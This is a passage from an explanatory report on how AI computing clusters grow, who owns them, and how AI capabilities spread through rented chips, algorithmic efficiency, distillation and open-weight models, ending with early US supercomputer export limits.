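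Nobody has a reason to spend money just to raise the 500th score, and 280 institutions would buy such machines only if they had work for them. Anyone with a few million dollars can buy an old leader's speed, but in 15 years fewer than 500 owners had done so and put a result on the list. A 15-year lag therefore does not mean that the speed is still expensive.

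## How AI computing clusters grow and who owns them

AI clusters have grown much faster than the machines on the TOP500. The leading clusters became about 2.5 times faster each year between 2019 and early 2025, and since mid-2024 the record for a single site has more than tripled each year. Other sites match a record within about a year after it is set, far sooner than on the TOP500, but most of those sites belong to the same few American companies.

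### How researchers count AI clusters

Most owners of AI clusters do not submit them to the TOP500, so researchers have to find the machines themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 501 clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones. To qualify, a cluster had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1 percent of the speed of the fastest AI cluster at the time.

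Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows produced more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted names and chip counts from them, leaving about 2,500 candidates for people to check. The TOP500 was another source, because an entry's number of accelerator cores shows how many chips it has.

The speed of a cluster in this dataset is the number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's theoretical maximum speed for each, so it corresponds to Rpeak rather than Rmax. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed. One H100 can theoretically do 990 Tflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

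The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. It includes about 43 percent of the H100s that Meta reported owning, but less than 4 percent of the chips Google makes for itself and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the private share is probably higher than the dataset suggests. Coverage is better for the largest machines, and the researchers found a matching cluster for about half of the 25 largest known training runs.

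### Growth in speed, cost and power

For the growth rates, Pilz and colleagues used the 57 clusters that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

| Leading AI clusters, 2019 to early 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.5 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 |
| Power | 2.0 |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 |

The speed of AI clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their cost by 1.9, so speed per dollar rose by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Speed per dollar improved at about the same rate for American flagship supercomputers between Summit and El Capitan, but spending on them grew more slowly. Higher spending accounts for about 70 percent of the doublings in the speed of AI clusters, compared with about a third for the flagships.

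The leading cluster's performance grew more slowly than the fitted trend. Summit led in June 2019 with 3.46 Eflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), with 198 Eflop/s. That is a 57-fold rise in less than six years, or a factor of about 2.0 a year. The trend line is steeper because Summit, which the US government had bought for science, was already well above it in 2019.

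Pilz and colleagues compare their annual growth factor of 2.5 for AI clusters with one of 1.45 for the top TOP500 system from 1994 to 2023, which they take from another study. The 1.45 looks too low, because the top score rose from 143.4 Gflop/s in June 1994 to 1.194 Eflop/s in June 2023, a factor of about 1.73 a year. Both rates are below the 2.5 for AI clusters.

Growth has sped up since the dataset ended. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in June 2026 that the record for a single site had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate is based on ten record-setting steps. When the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates to account for possible errors, most results fell between a factor of 2.3 and 5.1 a year.

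### Why Rmax cannot rank AI clusters

Even if every owner ran HPL, it would rank AI clusters in the wrong order, because it measures FP64 speed and AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar HPL scores, 561 and 442 Pflop/s. In 8-bit arithmetic, Eagle is nearly seven times as fast, at 29 Eflop/s against 4.3, because Fugaku has no chips designed for low precision.

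The gap between El Capitan and the largest AI clusters depends heavily on the precision used to compare them. El Capitan's theoretical 16-bit speed is about 44 Eflop/s, or 22 percent of Colossus's in March 2025. The largest site in late 2026 is Colossus 2, also in Memphis. Its first batch of about 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors began operating in October 2025. At 40 Tflop/s each in FP64 and 60 percent efficiency, that batch would have scored about 2.6 Eflop/s on HPL, less than one and a half times El Capitan's score. In 16-bit arithmetic, the batch was more than six times as fast as El Capitan, and by late 2026 the whole site was about 33 times as fast.

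Theoretical speed is also an imperfect way to rank clusters. El Capitan reaches only about 38 percent of its theoretical 16-bit maximum on HPL-MxP, the benchmark that allows low precision, and training runs typically reach about 40 percent of the theoretical maximum. A cluster with a slow network or immature software may do much worse. Pilz and colleagues cite an analysis that found AMD's MI300X less useful than the H100 for large-scale training despite its higher theoretical speed. No public benchmark covers enough of the largest clusters to replace estimates of theoretical speed.

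### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI now covers 99 AI data centers. It estimates their size from building permits, company disclosures and satellite images of cooling equipment. The table lists the five with the most computing power. IT power is the power capacity available to the computers, excluding cooling.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost | Owner of the chips | Users |
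|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | about $47 billion | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 MW | – | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 MW | – | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

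Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the cost of Stargate Abilene, in Texas, and its *AI data centers updates* gives the cost of New Carlisle. The figure for Colossus 2 is scaled up from an earlier estimate. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and $35.8 billion, and projected 1,824,000 H100-equivalents and $58.0 billion for early 2027. At Abilene's price per unit of speed, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta would each cost about $24 billion.

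Colossus 2 and Abilene both use Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, while Amazon's New Carlisle site uses the company's own Trainium chips. For each H100-equivalent, New Carlisle costs over 50% more than Abilene and uses over 50% more power. Amazon may still save money, because using its own chips means it doesn't depend on Nvidia for supply.

El Capitan cost $600 million, or about $14,000 per H100-equivalent, while Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. Some of the difference comes from what the figures include, since Abilene's capital cost appears to cover the buildings. Some of it may come from discounts that government laboratories get. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that companies have historically paid one and a half to two times as much per chip as these laboratories.

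These sites provide an early test of the forecasts that Pilz and colleagues made by extending their trends. They expected the following for June 2026:

| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Chips | 300,000 | at least 440,000 |
| Power | 600 MW | 946 MW, without cooling |
| Cost | $14 billion | $35.8 billion |

The forecast was too low on every measure. The two costs are not quite comparable, because the forecast left out the building. But if construction cost $10 billion per gigawatt, the figure Pilz and colleagues use, the hardware alone in Colossus 2 would still have cost about $26 billion, nearly twice the forecast.

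All of these sizes are estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a margin of a factor of 1.4 in either direction for about 80 percent of sites. The gaps between third, fourth and fifth place are well within that margin. A site may also run many separate jobs, so the largest site is not necessarily the largest cluster used to train a single model.

### An AI version of the lag

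Nobody publishes a ranked list of 500 AI clusters, so the TOP500's lag has no exact counterpart for them. The nearest equivalent is the time from when a cluster sets a size record until 10, 50 or 100 clusters are at least that large.

Two sources can provide such a count. The older dataset covers clusters of every size, but Epoch AI replaced it as the main source with the data center database. The page *Power & grid demand* reproduces the older dataset's 25 largest entries. Three of these are successive phases of Colossus, so the list covers 23 separate clusters. The newer database covers larger sites and gives dates. By June 11, 2026, 39 of its sites were operating.

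| Former leader | H100-equivalents | Clusters at least as large, older dataset | Sites at least as large, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2019 | 3,492 | 23 or more | 39 or more |
| Sunway OceanLight, 2021 | 6,008 | 23 or more | 39 or more |
| Frontier, 2023 | 14,566 | 13 | 39 or more |
| Colossus, September 2024 | 100,000 | 3 | 25 |

The two columns overlap, so they cannot be added. Each of the 39 sites was at least twice as large as Frontier. The smallest, at Sines in Portugal, had about 32,000 H100-equivalents. Many smaller clusters must also match Summit and OceanLight, but the newer database mostly leaves out sites planned for less than about 100 megawatts.

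Frontier took first place in June 2022. The tenth site in the newer database reached Frontier's size by March 2025, so the lag for ten sites was at most two years and nine months. The lag may have been shorter, because the database has few entries from before mid-2024. For the same reason, the database cannot show when the tenth cluster matched Summit or OceanLight.

The dates are better for more recent records. Colossus reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Amazon's New Carlisle site reached 300,000 in June 2025.

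| Record, in H100-equivalents | First site | Tenth site | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | September 2024 | October 2025 | 13 months |
| 200,000 | February 2025 | January 2026 | 11 months |
| 300,000 | June 2025 | 7 sites by June 2026 | over 11 months |

Individual dates may be wrong by three to six months, so the first two lags are not meaningfully different. Both are much shorter than any comparable lag on the TOP500, where four and a half years after Frontier reached 1 Eflop/s, only five systems had done so.

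The formula for the lag gives a similar answer. In June 2026 the largest site was about 3.6 times the size of the tenth. If the tenth site grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, as the record has, it needs

ln(3.6) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 1.1 years

to catch up. At the growth rate of the TOP500's entry level, the same gap would take 11 years to close.

The lags for the 50th and 100th clusters cannot be calculated because too much of the world's computing power is missing from the data. At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had located 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation, compared with 20.2 million sold through 2025. If only a tenth of the remaining 15 million were in clusters of Frontier's size, there would be about 100 such clusters. The 100th cluster has therefore probably passed Frontier, within about four years of when Frontier took the lead, but nobody has published a list that would confirm this.

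Total chip sales also limit how many clusters can have matched an old record. Five hundred clusters as large as Frontier would need 7.3 million H100-equivalents, or 36 percent of the total sold through 2025. That is possible, but only if owners divided their chips into enough clusters of that size. Five hundred clusters as large as Colossus was in September 2024 would need 50 million, two and a half times the total, so the 500th-largest AI cluster could not have matched that size by the start of 2026.

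Counting sites also exaggerates how widely computing power has spread. Of the 25 sites that had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026, Google owned the chips in seven, Microsoft and Meta in four each, Amazon in three, SpaceXAI in two, and Oracle, Alibaba, CoreWeave and Fluidstack in one each. The database lists no owner for the remaining site, in Malaysia. It therefore took at least 21 months to reach ten owners, compared with 13 months to reach ten sites, and longer if the Malaysian chips belong to one of the nine named owners.

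### Matching the GPT-4 cluster today

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023, on a cluster of about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Each A100 can theoretically do 312 Tflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster's speed was

25,000 × 312 Tflop/s = 7.8 Eflop/s.

Later chips can provide the same speed in much smaller numbers.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit speed | Chips needed for 7.8 Eflop/s |
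|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 Tflop/s | 25,000 |
| H100 | 990 Tflop/s | about 7,900 |
| B200 | 2,250 Tflop/s | about 3,500 |
| Rubin | 4,000 Tflop/s | about 2,000 |

Abilene's capital cost is about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, or $70,000 per B200, including its share of the network, power supply and building. At that price, a cluster of 3,500 B200s would cost about $240 million. The hardware without the building might cost about $180 million. A buyer of 3,500 chips would probably pay more per chip than Oracle does for 400,000, and Epoch AI's cost figures are estimates. Still, the total is likely to be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, less than the price of El Capitan.

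The power needed for a given speed has fallen too. Based on the older dataset's entry for an Oracle cluster of A100s, 25,000 of those chips would need about 21 megawatts, including cooling. At Abilene's efficiency, matching their speed takes 6.4 megawatts of IT power, or 8 to 10 with cooling.

All 23 clusters in the older dataset's top entries are at least as large as the GPT-4 cluster. Their owners are more varied than those of the largest sites and include the Swiss federal institutes of technology, the operators of Germany's JUPITER, the cloud company Nebius in Finland and the American start-up Imbue. Owning such a cluster is not enough to reproduce GPT-4, which also required data and skilled researchers. But an organization can rent the chips, and better algorithms have reduced the computation it needs.

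Many organizations can now afford a cluster as fast as the GPT-4 cluster, but the largest sites have become far faster. Abilene is about 130 times as fast, and Colossus 2 almost 190 times.

### Who owns the computing power

According to Pilz and colleagues, companies overtook governments and universities as the private share of AI computing power in their dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The fastest private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and the fastest public ones by 1.9. Public machines improved quickly by the standards of the TOP500, but governments build only a few, while companies need dozens to train models and serve their users.

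Epoch AI calculated from records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that came from chips Google designed itself. These shares are based on chip sales rather than a search for clusters, so the older dataset's poor coverage of Google doesn't affect them.

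The five firms' share rose while the lag between sites was only about a year. Both can happen because many of the sites that catch up with a record belong to the company that set it or to one of its largest rivals.

In March 2025, about 75 percent of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset was located in the United States and 15 percent in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be prominent in supercomputing, had very little. The Chinese figure is less certain because the researchers could not tell whether its fall from about 40 percent at the start of 2022 was real or came from gaps in the data. A market research firm's estimates suggest that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of Chinese capacity, about the same as elsewhere.

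Huawei owns one of China's largest sites, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put it at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, with 170 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That month, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the site at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The newer estimate for Colossus 2 lowers the share to 5.5 percent.

Horinger reached that size in August 2026, exactly two years after a Google site in Nebraska held the record with about 80,000. The site is therefore only two years behind, although it has less than a tenth of the leader's speed. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had already passed 100,000 in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's June data.

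Huawei is limited more by a shortage of chips than by money or electricity. It cannot make enough chips, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units supplied with data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Money and electricity are smaller obstacles, although each H100-equivalent at Horinger costs about $79,000 and uses 2.1 kilowatts, both roughly two and a half times the figures for Colossus 2.

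The company that uses a cluster is not always the one that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, depend almost entirely on the five largest owners for their computing power, though Anthropic now also uses both Colossus sites. Together, they use four of the world's five largest sites but own none of the chips there.

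## How AI capability reaches those without the largest clusters

An organization can use an AI capability without owning a cluster as large as the one that first produced it. It can rent chips, buy cheaper ones, train with better algorithms, copy a larger model's behavior or download a finished model. These routes widen access much faster than performance rises at the bottom of the TOP500. The cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of roughly 3.5 each year, and the cost of running one falls by a factor of about 13 for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model. The best downloadable models are about four to ten months behind the best closed ones.

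The owners of the largest clusters benefit from most of the same improvements, so they still tend to reach new capabilities first.

### Renting chips

A developer trains a model once, so a renter pays for a few months of a cluster's life instead of all of it. GPT-4 shows how much this saves. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The cluster that OpenAI reportedly used had a theoretical speed of 7.8 Eflop/s. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would have lasted

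2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 7.8 × 10^18) ≈ 6.7 million seconds,

or 78 days. A cluster of the same speed would cost about $240 million to buy today. If it lasts five years, 78 days of use account for about $10 million of the purchase price, and electricity adds about $2 million. A rental company also has to cover staff, idle time and profit, so a customer might pay two or three times as much. That is still far less than the price of the cluster.

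But renters compete with very large customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. A university that wants 3,500 chips for 78 days is a much less attractive customer. Renting is easiest for small jobs, such as adapting or running a model someone else has trained.

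### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

The price-performance of a chip is the amount of computation it provides per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a doubling every two years between 2006 and 2021 for the graphics chips used in AI, or about 1.4-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5-fold a year for computing in general over six decades. The newest figure, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 1.3-fold a year. Low-precision arithmetic has added up to another factor of ten for some chips, but developers can halve the number of bits, from 16 to 8 to 4, only a limited number of times.

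Algorithmic efficiency has improved faster. It measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it rises when researchers find a better network design, a better way to adjust the network during training or a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That corresponds to

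2^(12 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 2.7

times less computation each year. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months. For image recognition, the halving time is about nine months.

### Cutting a $100 million training run to $1 million

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. For the same result to cost $1 million, the price must fall by a factor of 100. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the wait is

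ln(100) ÷ ln(g).

The formula is the same as for the TOP500 lag, but with a ratio of prices instead of speeds. If only chips improve, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the wait is about 14 years. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed to a third each year, the combined improvement is a factor of 4.2 a year and the wait is just over three years.

At the newest chip rate of 1.3, the wait is almost 18 years for chips alone. Including Ho and colleagues' rate for algorithms gives g = 1.3 × 2.7 ≈ 3.5 and a wait of 3.7 years. Across their confidence interval, the wait ranges from 2.2 to 5.5 years.

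Actual training prices have fallen at about this pace. Pilz, Heim and Brown report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2-fold a year.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates 2.1-fold a year by reconstructing the gains from individual inventions. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, instead examines how much computation later models needed to match an earlier model's capability. This gives 60-fold or 16-fold a year, depending on how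 the data are averaged. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

| Source of the rate for algorithms | Reduction in computation per year | Years from $100 million to $1 million, with chips at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | none | 17.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 4.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 3.7 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 1.4 |

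The MIRI rate is probably too high for this purpose. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also use more computation for each answer, which can make up for less training but makes them more expensive to run.

Comparing individual models can give even more extreme results. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher in January 2026 than xAI's Grok 4 had in July 2025, with an estimated 86 times less training computation. Part of that difference arises because Grok 4 used much more computation than its score required. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat that score only a month after Grok 4's release with about an eighth of the computation. Treating the whole difference between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 as progress over time would give an annual rate in the thousands. Epoch AI also labels the computation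 figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

A comparison with GPT-4 gives a more believable result. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, was trained with about a fifth of the computation used for GPT-4 and scored much higher. The computation needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell at least 2.1-fold a year over the 26 months between the two releases.

These figures exclude researchers' salaries, data purchases and the failed experiments that precede a successful run. A newcomer who spends $1 million on chips would therefore need considerably more in total.

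### The cost of running a model

A model is trained once, but running it costs money every time someone uses it. Users who can pay for access don't have to train a model themselves, so for most people the price that matters is the price of using one.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. On average the cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

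The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors arrive. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition can lower a price only until the extra profit is gone, whereas technical progress can continue. To separate the two, *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open models, which should be close to cost because any cloud company can run them. After removing the fall in chip prices, it finds that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model about threefold a year. Multiplying by 1.3 for chips gives 3.9-fold a year, not far from the slower rate that Roodman and Bye found for older capabilities. For a forecast several years ahead, 4-fold a year is a safer assumption than 13-fold.

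*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much smaller figure, based on a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. After adjusting for model quality, Zhu found that the list price per token fell about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. The index did not fall in the last six months of that period.

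Roodman and Bye track the cost of a whole answer from whichever model is cheapest at a fixed score, while Zhu tracks the price per token across the full range of models on sale, including many that are poor value. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish a decline, but those data include only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some level in Epoch AI's data, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

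Roodman and Bye's measure is more relevant for someone with a fixed task who is willing to change models. Changing is necessary because, in Zhu's results, the price of a given model fell only about 7 percent a year, and nearly all the savings came from new models.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. A developer who has the teacher's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word. These probabilities contain more information than the chosen word alone, because they include the alternatives that were nearly as likely.

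A student model trained by distillation can do much of what its teacher does with fewer weights, so it needs less memory and less arithmetic for each word. Someone must train the teacher first, so the method is better for catching up than for taking the lead.

The lag between small models and the best large ones is the nearest available measure of how quickly AI capability reaches those without the largest clusters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* lists the four performance measures behind this result, including a science exam and a ranking by users' preferences. The lag reflects the combined effect of distillation and better algorithms and data, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

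*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that efficiency matters most below the frontier. The most advanced models lead mainly because they use more computation, while developers' technical skill matters more for fitting a known capability into a smaller, cheaper model.

### Published weights

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. This spreads a capability more completely than any other route, because users don't need the money to train a model or permission to use it. Developers cannot recall weights that have been downloaded, whereas a company that sells access over the internet can block a customer or add safeguards later.

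Most estimates put open-weight models well under a year behind closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of the lag in computer hacking and defense, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

| Capability | Delay in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
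| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | Semafor, August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Models that fit on a consumer chip | 12 or less | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

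The longer delay on private benchmarks is probably more accurate, because the questions and answers in public benchmarks circulate on the internet and developers can train on them.

All these delays measure the time taken to match a fixed level of ability, so a short delay can accompany a large gap in current ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. Both scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

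Open-weight models can already be capable enough for serious attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Some large AI models are free to download but need expensive hardware to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's B200 has up to 192 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least eight of them, which would cost about $560,000 at Stargate Abilene's price per chip. A top consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes. A university could run Kimi K3 itself, but an individual would have to use a smaller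 model or pay a cloud company by the token.

This route also depends on a few developers continuing to pay for large training runs and give away the results. If they stopped, the delay would start to grow immediately.

### Why the largest owners still get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training computation, which depends on both chip prices and algorithms. When it rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance, which helps the largest spenders too (the performance effect).

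Suppose a capability would cost $3.5 billion to produce today and compute efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year. Three developers have fixed training budgets.

| Budget | Years until the developer can afford the capability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 |
| $10 million | 4.7 |
| $100,000 | 8.4 |

All three developers gain the capability, but by the time the second can train a model with it, the first can carry out a training run equivalent to 100 times as much computation. The efficiency gain multiplies each developer's effective computation by the same factor, so their relative positions don't change.

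These delays depend heavily on the rate of progress. With chips improving 1.3-fold and algorithms 20-fold, the smallest developer would follow the largest after less than three years instead of more than seven. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why this matters using the example of biological weapons design. If progress is fast enough, novices could train a dangerous model soon after the leading companies first produce one.

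In practice, the leaders' budgets are growing. The computation used in the largest training runs has increased about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Algorithms also improve 2.7-fold a year, so the combined effect is equivalent to increasing computation 13.5-fold a year with unchanged algorithms. The equivalent figure for a university with a constant budget is 3.5-fold, so the relative gap grows almost fourfold a year. As on the TOP500, this widening gap doesn't delay the university in matching an old result.

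Leaders also keep some of their methods secret. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it studied, while developers' efficiency differed by up to 61-fold. Smaller developers may therefore progress more slowly than industry averages suggest.

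Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the lead to matter less where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves the results and everyone else can catch up. A small lead can still be valuable in direct competition. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals may take most of the profit, even if they are all excellent.

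### Efficiency gains that appear only at large scale

The performance effect may favor large developers more than this simple model implies. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and of the older LSTM networks, which process text one word at a time. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one, so the Transformers' advantage grew as the target rose.

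These results, extrapolated to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, imply a gain of about 350-fold from Transformers alone and 3,360-fold from all the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues considered. The total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from better algorithms than developers with small budgets. The large-scale figures are uncertain because the biggest network in the experiments had only 29 million weights.

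This should not prevent a developer with $1 million from reproducing an old leader's model. At Abilene's capital cost, $1 million buys about 32 H100-equivalents. Those chips, running for a year at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, perform about 4 × 10^23 operations, which is about 30 times the amount of computation at which the estimated gains were so large. The finding matters more to students and hobbyists, who work at far smaller scales.

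Past progress may not continue, because GPT-4 was already a Transformer and switching from LSTMs can't reduce the computing power needed to match it. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point, as Gundlach and colleagues show with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. As these models get larger, their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but they remain about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate of improvement by that comparison is zero.

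*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever-larger models. If growth in computing slowed, they might put more effort into methods that help at small scale.

### Heavy computing at the time of use and chip shortages

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this extra work is worth as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, but it makes each answer much more expensive. A developer can therefore save on training and pass the cost on to users. In January 2025, answering a million science questions cost $300,000, or 30 cents each, which was too much for many research groups. By mid-2026, answering a million questions to the same standard cost $400. New capabilities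 are likely to follow the same pattern, with only well-funded users able to apply them widely at first.

Even when everyone has the same model, owners of large clusters can run many more copies of it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agents also need fast memory and fast connections between chips, and newer chips have improved both. Much of the capacity to run agents belongs to the few companies that own the largest sites.

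Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, but only a severe shortage could stop the cost of training from falling. If chips stopped getting cheaper and algorithms kept improving 2.7-fold a year, the $100 million run would cost $1 million after 4.6 years instead of 3.7. A one-time doubling of chip prices would add about half a year.

These calculations assume that a buyer can get chips at some price. If manufacturers reserve their output for customers who order hundreds of thousands at a time, a small developer may have to wait no matter how much it can pay. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which already limits Huawei, would especially hurt anyone who wants to run a very large open model, because all the model's weights have to fit in memory.

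## How governments have set limits on computing power

A law that restricts powerful computers has to set a threshold, and any fixed threshold goes out of date as computing power spreads. The United States raised its limit on supercomputer exports almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002 because ordinary computers kept reaching it. Some current AI laws also use fixed thresholds, so they cover more developers each year.

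### The American limits on supercomputer exports

During the Cold War, the United States restricted computer sales to communist countries. In 1984 it also agreed with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, to coordinate exports to the rest of the world. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, the two governments at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In June 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

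MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials added up the operations a computer's processors could complete each second, gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, and roughly adjusted for the performance lost when many processors work together. They didn't need to run a program, so the measure resembles Rpeak more than Rmax, although it also counts operations on whole numbers. Exporters needed a government license for any machine above the limit and often had to arrange safeguards, such as 24-hour surveillance of the computer.

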